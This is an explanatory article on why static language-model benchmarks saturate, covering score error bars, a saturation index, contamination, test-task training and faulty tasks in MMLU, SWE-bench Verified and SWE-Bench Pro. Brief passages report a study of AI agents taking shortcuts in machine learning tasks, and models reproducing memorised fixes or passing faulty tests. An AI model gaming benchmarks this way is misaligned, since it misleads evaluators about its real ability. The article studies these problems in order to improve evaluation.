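# Why static benchmarks for language models saturate, and how models are compared without an answer key

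## What is a static benchmark, and when is it saturated?

A benchmark is a shared test that researchers use to compare machine learning models. For language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, it usually consists of a few hundred to several thousand tasks with known correct answers. A fixed procedure marks each model's responses, and the share of correct responses is the model's score. A benchmark is static if its tasks and marking stay the same as models improve. On many of the best-known static benchmarks, the leading models' scores are now so close to the top, and to each other, that researchers can no longer tell from them which model is better. Researchers call this saturation. Evaluators have responded by creating harder tests and by comparing two models' outputs side by side to judge which is better, which doesn't require an answer key.

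Benchmarking is older than language models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces its modern form to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the American military research agency, had funded grand promises about machine vision and translation and wanted to know whether anyone was making progress. DARPA published data for one concrete problem and scored every entry on data that the builders had not seen. The paper lists four components of such a benchmark: a problem, a dataset with separate parts for training and evaluation, a metric that turns responses into a score, and a public leaderboard that ranks the models. Language-model benchmarks mostly omit the training part because developers have already trained their models on large amounts of web text.

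### Tasks, keys and ground truth

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to mark. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test, now known as MMLU, of 14,079 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. One high-school mathematics question is "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?", with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. Evaluators mark responses against a list of reference answers, called the answer key, which has option B, 76, for this question. A model that subtracts 25 from 100 and picks 75 gets no partial credit. Random guessing gives a score of 25% on the test, and GPT-3, the largest model tested, scored 43.9%.

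Code needs a different check, because a correct program can be written in many ways. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote 164 small programming problems, the HumanEval benchmark, and marked each response by running it. One problem asks for a function that adds up the odd numbers in even positions of a list, counting positions from zero. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the right output is 12, since 5 and 7 are in positions 0 and 2. A program that didn't check for oddness would also return 12, but on the list 30, 13, 24, 321 it would return 54 instead of 0. Because one test is not enough, HumanEval has an average of 7.7 per problem. Chen and colleagues also tried scoring programs by their textual similarity to a reference solution, but right and wrong programs often got similar scores.

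The ground truth is the correct outcome, determined independently of the models being tested. For example, we can use arithmetic to find how many numbers the list from 25 to 100 contains, and we can run a program to see what it returns. A proof checker or the rules of a game can also supply the ground truth. Answer keys and test programs are people's attempts to write it down, and they sometimes contain mistakes.

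Ground truth does not depend on which models exist, so scores from different years share one scale and show progress without the models being run side by side. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of 198 graduate-level science questions that expert validators answered correctly and that at most one of three non-experts did. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, GPT-3.5 scores 30.56%, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o 50.25%, GPT-5 85.61%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February 2026, 95.45%.

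Benchmark scores are comparable only if evaluators prompt and mark every model in the same way. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024. The research group Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and got a mean of 55%, plus or minus 3 points. This 10-point discrepancy is larger than the gap between most neighbouring models on a leaderboard. Epoch AI attributes the discrepancy to differences in evaluation settings, but could not identify which ones.

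In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt observes that in the image-recognition research of the 2010s, the ranking of models on one dataset largely carried over to others, but their absolute scores did not. He thinks rankings have become less stable for language models. Still, if the ranking is a benchmark's most dependable result, a benchmark on which the best models tie has lost much of its value.

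### How precise is a score?

A score is an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that would test the same skill. Another draw would have given a somewhat different score. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this chance variation, is

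SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and a 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. For a score of 94% on 198 questions the standard error is 1.7 percentage points and the interval runs from 90.7% to 97.3%. For 90% it runs from 85.8% to 94.2%. On the 14,079 questions of MMLU, a score of 90% has a standard error of only a quarter of a point. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

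The formula assumes that the questions are independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a true standard error about three times as large as the simple one. The formula is also unreliable for scores near the ceiling, which are the ones that matter for saturation. If a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the model could still get another question wrong. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which for 94% on 198 questions runs from 89.8% to 96.5%, slightly lower than the usual interval.

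The difference between two models' scores includes the error in each score. The simplest formula for the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which comes to 2.7 points for scores of 94% and 90% on 198 questions. The 4-point gap is 1.47 standard errors, less than the 1.96 needed for significance at the 95% level.

This calculation ignores that both models answered the same questions, which can change the conclusion. Scores of 94% and 90% mean roughly 12 and 20 wrong answers. If the better model's 12 errors are all among the other's 20, the models differ on only eight questions, all in the better model's favour, and the gap is 2.9 standard errors. If the errors are independent, the gap is 1.5 standard errors, as before. Real models fall somewhere in between because they tend to get the same questions wrong. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than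 a hundred thousand pairs of models question by question and offers the rule of thumb that the standard error of the difference is about as large as that of a single score. By that rule, the gap is about two standard errors, which is roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. The question-by-question calculation can't be done from a leaderboard that lists only total scores.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. On GPQA Diamond, some pairs of models differ significantly in accuracy on the benchmark's 198 questions but not on the wider universe. Someone who wants to know which model is better at graduate science needs the wider comparison, which has larger error bars.

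### Saturation, stagnation and human level

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found high saturation in nearly half of 60 benchmarks. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and are approaching the highest level that the evidence suggests the benchmark allows. If the scores are indistinguishable but still well below any ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. A breakthrough in model design can separate the models again on a stagnated benchmark, but there is no room for this at a true ceiling. Akhtar and Reuel's (2026) slides for the paper give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, as an example of stagnation that can end this way.

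Reaching human level is different from either, because a test can still separate models that have passed it. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page lists an accuracy of 65% for PhD experts and 96.3% for the best model, though other estimates of the expert figure are higher. On the Vals AI leaderboard, o3 is also above 65%, but its score of 84.09% trails the leader's 95.45% by nearly four standard errors, even by the simple formula. Human baselines are also hard to obtain and inconsistently measured, which is another reason Akhtar and colleagues leave them out of the definition.

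### The saturation index

To put a number on saturation, Akhtar and colleagues take the scores of the first and the fifth model on a leaderboard, s₁ and s₅, and divide the gap by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and then S = exp(−R²)

S is 1 when the two scores are identical and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. Values under 0.01 are classed as very low, those up to 0.3 as low, up to 0.7 as moderate, up to 0.9 as high, and above 0.9 as very high.

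On a test of 198 questions where the first model scores 94% and the fifth scores 90%, R is 1.47 and S is about 0.11, so saturation is "low". This calculation uses the full number of questions, n, but the paper's default is to use the square root of n, here about 14. It does this because test sizes in its sample run from a few dozen to several hundred thousand, and the largest tests would otherwise have almost no measured noise. With 14 in place of 198, the standard error grows to 10.2 points, R drops to 0.39 and S rises to 0.86, so saturation is "high".

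By the paper's 95% criterion, the first and fifth models are indistinguishable in both versions, since neither value of R reaches 1.96. A benchmark can have "low" saturation even when its top models are indistinguishable, because an R of 1.96 corresponds to an S of about 0.02, and nearly all of the "low" bin is above that value.

Taking the square root has no basis in sampling theory, and it greatly reduces the influence of test size, so that MMLU's 14,079 questions count as 119. Akhtar and colleagues tested its effect by changing the exponent on n from 0.5 to 1, which restores the full test size. The order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 (18.3%) stayed in the same bin. They report that most changes are between neighbouring bins, but most of their five published case studies move more than one bin when the full test size is used. The table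 gives both versions, together with GPQA Diamond from the Vals AI leaderboard on September 1, 2026.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | S with √n (default) | S with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.99, very high | 0.70, high |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 198 | 1.51 | 0.97, very high | 0.64, moderate |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.00 | 0.92, very high | 0.14, low |
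| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.90 | 0.77, high | under 0.001, very low |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.70 | 0.55, moderate | under 0.001, very low |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.40 | 0.22, low | under 0.001, very low |

The order is the same in both columns, but every label changes. The mismatch is worst for MATH-500, which is clearly saturated, with its five best models scoring between 98.2% and 99.2%, yet gets a label of low saturation when the index uses the full test size. The index is therefore reasonable evidence that one benchmark is more saturated than another, but poor evidence that any particular benchmark is saturated.

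The index S also covers only half of the definition. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score any model has reached as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the leading model is always at that ceiling, whatever its score. LiveBench has the highest index in the table even though its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation. Judging whether a benchmark is saturated requires looking at the level of the scores as well as at S.

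### Good news or bad news

Saturation can simply mean that models have mastered the task. For years, researchers tested new methods on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Accuracy has reached about 99.87%, and researchers regard the benchmark as essentially solved. This saturation is not a problem, and no harder version of MNIST is needed.

Alternatively, the models may still differ, but the test is too coarse to show it. Vals AI no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new models because it considers performance saturated. The gap between first and fifth place in its final table is three questions out of 198. Separating two such scores at the 95% level would take nearly 1,700 questions of the same kind, by the simple formula. The models may well differ in how reliably they reason about science, but a three-question gap doesn't show whether they do.

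You cannot tell from the scores alone which of the two has happened. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a benchmark score measures performance on one dataset, and that any larger claim, such as mastery of a field, needs further premises, such as that the questions represent the field and that the result would hold if the questions changed. Saturation does harm when those premises fail. Akhtar and Reuel call a saturated benchmark with known validity problems the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about a model's capabilities has been settled. Their concern is with regulators, who use benchmarks in high-stakes decisions and often cannot update their lists as fast as the tests become outdated.

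## Why do benchmarks run out?

Language models have been saturating tests of general knowledge and language ability since 2019. Academic researchers released GLUE, a set of nine tests of English comprehension, in April 2018. One of its tasks is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The best system at launch averaged about 70 points. Just over a year later, XLNet scored 88.4, above the human baseline of 87.1. A harder set, SuperGLUE, came out in May 2019. The best score was then about 71, and models passed the human baseline of 89.8 in January 2021.

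MMLU, a multiple-choice test, lasted longer. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in September 2020, and GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023. By the summer of 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported best scores between 88% and 89%. MMLU's successor, MMLU-Pro, was released in June 2024 and offers up to ten options per question instead of four, which lowers the score from guessing to about 10%. GPT-4o had the highest initial score, 72.6%. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 90.1%, and evaluators soon began to retire the test. Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* page (2026), now archived, lists a top score of 92.38% for Claude Fable 5.1.

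GPQA is older than MMLU-Pro but was harder for models. GPT-4 scored 38.8% on its Diamond subset in November 2023. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, says it was only really saturated in the winter of 2025. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, from autumn 2026, OpenAI reports 96.0% for the new model and between 92.6% and 95.3% for five others, but gives no MMLU or MMLU-Pro scores.

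| Benchmark | Released | Best score at release | Latest top score | Useful for about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | 70 | 91 | 1 year |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71 | 91 | 1½ years |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% | 92% | 4 years |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 38.8% | 96.0% | 2 years |
| MMLU-Pro | June 2024 | 72.6% | 92.4% | 1½ years |

The last column is approximate. For GLUE and SuperGLUE, it gives the time until a model passed the human baseline, and for the others, the time until the best models' scores clustered near the top. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that tests intended to be challenging for years now saturate in months, but the lifetimes of the five tests in the table don't steadily decline. The three tests on which models initially scored around 70 lasted one to two years, and the two on which they initially scored below 45 lasted two and four years.

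The best scores on a benchmark can converge for four reasons: models get better at the task, the test is too small to detect the remaining differences, developers tune their models to the test, or the models have already seen the questions. These causes often occur together, but they require different responses.

### Real gains in ability

The questions in a test cover a limited range of difficulty. While nearly all of them are too hard for a model, its score hardly changes as it improves. The score climbs quickly once the model's ability reaches that range, then levels off once the model is past it. A static benchmark is therefore informative only while the best models are within its range, and a sudden jump in ability can take them past most of that range at once.

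Burnham counts three such jumps. Around the time of GPT-4, models became able to do most of the easier question-answering and language tasks. Then came reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first of these, OpenAI's o1, saturated some supposedly hard mathematics benchmarks as soon as it was released. More recently, coding agents started to work. GPQA remained unsaturated when reasoning models arrived, although o1 scores 73% on Vals AI's leaderboard, compared with about 50% for GPT-4o. Burnham attributes GPQA's durability to the effort its makers put into it. They paid several experts to review each question and had them try questions from each other's fields, to check that a chemistry question was hard for a physicist.

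Some benchmark tasks become too easy before they are published. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch AI, has been building MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Models could do many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. Developers couldn't have tuned their models to an unpublished benchmark, so exposure to the test can't explain this, although the models may have seen the original programs' code elsewhere.

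There is also evidence outside benchmarks that models have improved. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, where the previous bound was 240. The model could not have memorised this result, because it was new. This doesn't rule out contamination in the model's 96.0% score on GPQA Diamond, but it makes it hard to argue that high scores in science and mathematics come mostly from leaked tests.

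### Small test sets

A test large enough to compare weak models can be too small to compare strong ones. Suppose a new model makes half as many errors as the old one. If this raises the score from 60% to 80%, about 40 questions are enough to make the difference significant at the 95% level, by the simple formula for independent errors. If it raises the score from 96% to 98%, about 560 questions are needed. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, which is easily enough to detect a model with half the error rate of GPT-4 but too few to reliably detect one with half the error rate of GPT-6 Astra.

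Benchmarks with more questions give more precise scores. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* page (2026) lists the model's margin of error as 1.86 points on GPQA Diamond and 0.27 points on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions. The top two models on MMLU-Pro are 0.79 points apart, roughly two standard errors of the difference, so the benchmark can still just about distinguish them. Evaluators have retired it because the top scores leave so little room for improvement. GPQA Diamond also has little room left, and it is too imprecise to separate even the first and fifth models.

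Adding more questions of the same kind would make the scores more precise, but the best models would still score near the maximum. It would also be expensive for a test whose questions took teams of experts to write and check.

### Repeated optimisation against a fixed target

Developers train many variants of a model, compare them on benchmarks, and keep what works. These choices let information about the test into the model even if nobody ever trains on the test questions.

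Part of the effect is luck. Suppose 20 variants of a model would each answer 90% of an endless supply of GPQA-like questions correctly. On a set of 198 questions, their scores would vary with a standard error of 2.1 points. If their errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 94% on average, so a developer who reported only that score would gain four points without improving the model. Real variants of one model share many of their errors, so the actual gain is smaller, and it disappears on new questions.

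Specialisation is the other part, and it is more durable. The teams that built the Gemma and Llama 3 language models chose their training data mix by testing how different mixes affected benchmark scores. A model trained this way really is better at questions like those in the benchmark. Whether it is better at anything else depends on how well the benchmark represents the skill it is named after.

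Statisticians would keep a test set private and use it sparingly. As Hardt points out in the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, machine learning researchers instead put their test sets on the internet, where popular ones draw millions of downloads. ImageNet, the image collection at the centre of the 2010s boom in image recognition, supported real improvements for nearly a decade, although in theory such heavy public use should have made test sets useless. Researchers later built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data deliberately unlike ImageNet in everything but size, and trained the main model designs of that era on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

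This is good evidence that heavy reuse of a test does not by itself make its rankings worthless, but the evidence is weaker for language models. In the ImageNet era, every entrant trained on the same images, so a better score had to come from a better design. Language-model developers choose their own training data, which gives them a much more powerful way to adapt to a test.

### Contamination

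Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Benchmarks are mostly public, people discuss and copy them online, and developers collect more training text from the web than anyone can read through. A model that has memorised the answers can get a perfect score without the ability the test is supposed to measure.

Developers try to filter test questions out of training data by searching for matching text, but this catches only exact or nearly exact copies. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that take shortcuts in machine learning tasks, reviews the ways around such filters. The filters miss paraphrased questions and questions from training sets derived from the benchmark, for example by having a model write variations on it.

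Outsiders mostly can't check whether a model was trained on test data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that most developers don't publish how much of a test appears in their training data, and nobody else has access to the data to measure it. This makes disputes hard to settle. For example, in 2025 critics said that Meta might have trained its Llama 4 models on benchmark test data, which Meta denied.

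One indirect check is to write new questions as similar as possible to the public ones and see whether scores fall. In 2024 the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a public set of grade-school word problems. People wrote about 1,200 new problems without help from language models and matched them to the originals in difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The drop tended to be larger for models better at reproducing the text of GSM8K, which suggests that some models had partly memorised it. The frontier models of the time showed little or no drop.

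A more recent comparison showed a far larger gap. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Models may have been trained on descriptions of these vulnerabilities, so OpenAI built a second version using vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% and 5.5%.

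Contamination may not explain the whole 61-point drop. Scale AI matched its new problems to the old ones, but OpenAI's account does not show that the new vulnerabilities are equally hard to exploit, and newer software may be better defended. The comparison does show that scoring 100% on the original did not mean the model had mastered the skill. The two models also differ by 33.5 points on the new version, compared with 21.5 on the original, so the newer model's advantage was not just better recall of old vulnerabilities.

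How much a leaked test inflates a score also depends on the model trained on it. Some experiments found that scores rise with the number of copies of a test in the training data, while others found almost no effect in models trained on very large amounts of text, as frontier models are. *The Contamination Paradox* explains this apparent conflict by proposing that how far a model memorises a test depends on its capacity, meaning its number of parameters, and its incentive, meaning how much memorising the test would reduce its overall prediction error in training. A few copies among trillions of words provide very little incentive. This fits the small drops in frontier models' scores on the new grade-school problems, and it means you can't tell how much a score is inflated just from finding a test question in the training data.

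### Models arrive differently prepared

A model can also gain an advantage by practising on thousands of questions similar to those in the test, even if it has never seen the test questions themselves. Hardt compares this to an exam in which a worse student who has crammed can beat a better student who hasn't. Few people would call such practice cheating, but it makes it hard to know whether a higher score reflects a better model or more preparation.

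Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much preparation matters. They took 56 models that had not yet been fine-tuned, that is, given further training for particular tasks. They divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, which is around the time when developers began to report adding instruction data and question-and-answer text to their main training runs. They then fitted each model's accuracy A on MMLU and on GSM8K with the equation

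A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, c is the point where scores start to rise, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one trained with the same computation. This advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, θ was small and no longer statistically significant. Older models improved a lot, including some that had been guessing at random and now gained double digits. Newer models improved little, presumably because they had already had similar training.

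Two further experiments support this interpretation. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the extra training to only some of the older models, those models gained an advantage about as large as the one the newer models had, and it vanished when all the models received more of the same training. Newer models had also shown no advantage on ARC and HellaSwag, which don't usually ask the model to choose a lettered option. When the researchers rewrote these tests in MMLU's format, an advantage for newer models appeared. Because the questions were the same, the newer models had probably become better at multiple-choice tests rather than memorised the answers.

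These results don't show that AI stopped improving in 2023, because the comparison holds computation fixed and developers have kept increasing it. The study's largest models have 70 billion parameters and predate the first reasoning models. It is also debatable whether the study should subtract the effect of practice, since a model trained on 600,000 mathematics problems may be more useful to someone who needs help with mathematics.

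The proposed remedy is to train every model on the same task data before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 models on 24 benchmarks, which required 1,464 fine-tuned models. They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The extra training raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76, meaning that agreement between two benchmarks rose from about 76% of model pairs to about 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

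That is strong evidence that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks, but the remedy is hard to use routinely. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt used only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples and, to save computation, only models with up to 14 billion parameters. The evaluator must also be able to train the model, which is difficult or impossible for many frontier models that developers offer only as a service. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) removes the need for training data by adapting the model on one example from the benchmark and then on the remaining questions. This brought the rankings on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, much closer together, but it still requires training each model.

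The remedy also compares models by their potential after adaptation, which an ordinary test does not measure. This helps a company choose a model to fine-tune, but someone who will use a model as it comes needs the ordinary score. Practice raises scores, so the remedy doesn't make room at the top of a saturated test.

### Sixty benchmarks compared

The most systematic study of which benchmarks run out is by Akhtar and colleagues, who introduced the saturation index. They started with 61 reports that large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, published between January 2022 and November 2025. The reports used 190 benchmarks, and a search of highly cited papers added two more. The researchers kept text-only benchmarks with public documentation, a clear scoring procedure and a reasonably current leaderboard. Benchmarks from the developer reports also had to appear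 in at least five of those reports. The researchers then added benchmarks of kinds that were too rare in the sample, such as multilingual ones, for a total of 60.

A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, question format, languages, authorship and known faults, along with its top five scores. One person annotated each benchmark and another reviewed the entry, before a final audit for inconsistencies. Some errors probably remain. A published example lists GPQA Diamond with 564 questions instead of 198. Correcting this raises its index from 0.80 to 0.88, which is still in the "high" category.

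Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. The share with high or very high saturation was 42.9% among benchmarks less than 24 months old and 54.5% among those older than 60 months. Akhtar and colleagues also tested six hypotheses about why benchmarks saturate.

| Hypothesis | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | Similar saturation in 56 public and 4 private tests | Rejected |
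| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | Higher rate in the 44 English-only tests, but they are 16 months older on average than the 16 multilingual ones | Not supported |
| Human-written tests resist saturation better than synthetic ones | Expert-written tests do better than others of similar age; synthetic tests also have low saturation, but are recent | Some support, for expert-written tests only |
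| Tests with fixed answer options saturate faster than open-ended ones | No meaningful difference between 28 and 31 tests | Not supported |
| Older and more widely used tests saturate faster | Saturation rises with age, but not significantly; no significant link to citations after accounting for age | Weak support for age, none for use |
| Tests with varied wording resist saturation better than tests built from templates | No significant difference between 46 and 14 tests (p = 0.10) | Not supported |

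They then fitted a statistical model to predict the index from all these properties together. Age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. They concluded that benchmarks run out mainly because of long exposure and limited precision, and that private test sets and open-ended questions offer little protection.

The trend toward more saturation in older benchmarks is not statistically significant on its own. With 60 benchmarks in three age groups, a single benchmark changes a group's rate by about 5 points on average, so the difference between 42.9% and 54.5% amounts to two or three benchmarks. Even if the trend is real, it could result from repeated optimisation or from ordinary progress, since the older tests were written for weaker models. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't identify the mechanism.

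The finding on private test sets rests on only four private benchmarks, too few for a reliable comparison. Even if none of the four had been saturated, and all 29 saturated benchmarks had been among the 56 public ones, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, would give a p-value of about 0.11, above the usual 0.05 threshold. That is the best possible result for secrecy. Comparing the index values themselves could be more sensitive, but with four private benchmarks it would still detect only a very large difference. The study is therefore not strong evidence for its conclusion, though the conclusion may well be right, because secrecy prevents contamination but does nothing about real gains in ability or a shortage of questions.

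The effect of test size has a different problem. Size is already part of the index's formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. If one benchmark has four times as many questions as another and the models score the same on both, the larger benchmark's index, at the default setting, is the square of the smaller one's. An index of 0.75, which is "high", becomes 0.56, which is "moderate". Part of the link between large tests and low saturation therefore comes from the formula, as does part of the statistical model's success at predicting the index. A fairer check would be whether larger tests have wider score gaps between the first and fifth models, before dividing by the standard error. Sampling theory still supports writing larger tests, and would do so even if Akhtar and colleagues had found no correlation.

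## How much of the ceiling is made of faulty tasks?

A perfect solver scores 100% on a benchmark only if every task is sound. When the answer key is wrong or the tests are unfair, correct work loses marks. The noise ceiling is the highest score that a sound solver could earn despite such faults. A sound solver here means one that does everything the task description asks but has no inside knowledge of the marking. If a share f of the tasks is faulty, and a sound solver passes a share g of those anyway, the ceiling is

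C = 1 − f + f·g

If 10% of the tasks are faulty, the ceiling is 90% for a solver that fails all of them and 95% for one that passes half. As the best models approach the ceiling, the differences between their scores depend more on the faulty tasks and less on ability.

For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU, 100 from each subject. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty. Some have the wrong answer in the key, some have two correct options or none, and some are unclear, such as one that refers to "equation 16" of a text it doesn't include. For a model that gets every sound question right, the ceiling is 93.5% if it gets none of the faulty ones right, and 95.1% if it gets a quarter of them right by guessing. The best models score about 92%, so only about 2 or 3 of the remaining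 8 points can still measure knowledge.

The faults are concentrated in certain subjects. In virology, the experts found fault with 57% of the questions. Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on all the virology questions, but between 86% and 93% on the sound ones. In professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the incorrect answer keys. Another possible explanation for the law results is that many of the questions don't say that US law applies, and a model can still give the expected answer by applying US law.

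### Unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified

Faults are harder to spot in coding benchmarks, where a task can have many correct solutions. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model the code of an open-source project and a user's description of a problem with it. The model changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. The project's developers wrote these tests to check their own fix for the problem, so the tests may fail other fixes that work equally well.

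OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026, progress had slowed, and the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

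The engineers found faults in 82 of the 138 tasks, or 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8%, they checked for functions that the description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other faults. In one task, the model has to make a diagram-drawing tool take account of type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't mention that name, so a model that solves the problem but calls its function something else fails.

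If the other 362 tasks are sound and correct solutions fail all 82 faulty ones, the ceiling is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The top score of 80.9% was less than 3 points lower. A model with that score fails about 95 tasks, and as many as 82 of these failures could be due to faulty tasks. The 59.4% fault rate can't be extended to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, and unfair tests are likely to be more common among those.

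There were also signs that models had been trained on the solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One came from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and its tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify. The model's reasoning mentioned roughly which version of Django had introduced the parameter. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, over up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced details of some original fixes, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks affected, so the effect on scores is unclear, though the 31 nearly impossible tasks alone are worth 6.2 points.

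Press (2026), one of SWE-bench's creators, argues that public tasks don't make such benchmarks invalid, because models score about 0% on them at first and so can't have memorised the answers. This is a good reply to the claim that public data alone makes a score meaningless, but it is weaker against OpenAI's evidence that later models could reproduce fixes.

### Scores above the ceiling on SWE-Bench Pro

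OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 faulty tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a parallel review, five engineers examined each suspicious task and found 249 faulty, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and stopped recommending it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*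 describes a task whose description called for one space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions failed.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, the ceiling should be about 70%, yet the best model scored 80.3%. This is partly because the tests in some broken tasks check too little, so incomplete work passes. These tasks don't lower the ceiling, because a correct solution also passes. The agents gave this as the fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and it was the engineers' most common choice for 9.4%. The table adds these tasks back to the ceiling, assuming they have no other fault.

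| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tasks, out of 731 | 200 | 249 |
| Ceiling if a sound solver fails all of them | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Faulty tasks whose tests check too little | 30 | 69 |
| Ceiling if a sound solver passes those | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Other faulty tasks that a model scoring 80.3% must have passed | at least 26 | at least 36 |

Weak tests therefore explain only some of the excess. The best model must also have passed at least 26 tasks with unfair tests or misleading descriptions. A model has also passed faulty tasks on SWE-bench Verified, where Anthropic later reported a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. Even if every task this model failed was faulty, it still passed about 51 of the 82 faulty tasks. Anthropic argues that memorisation doesn't explain the model's improvement.

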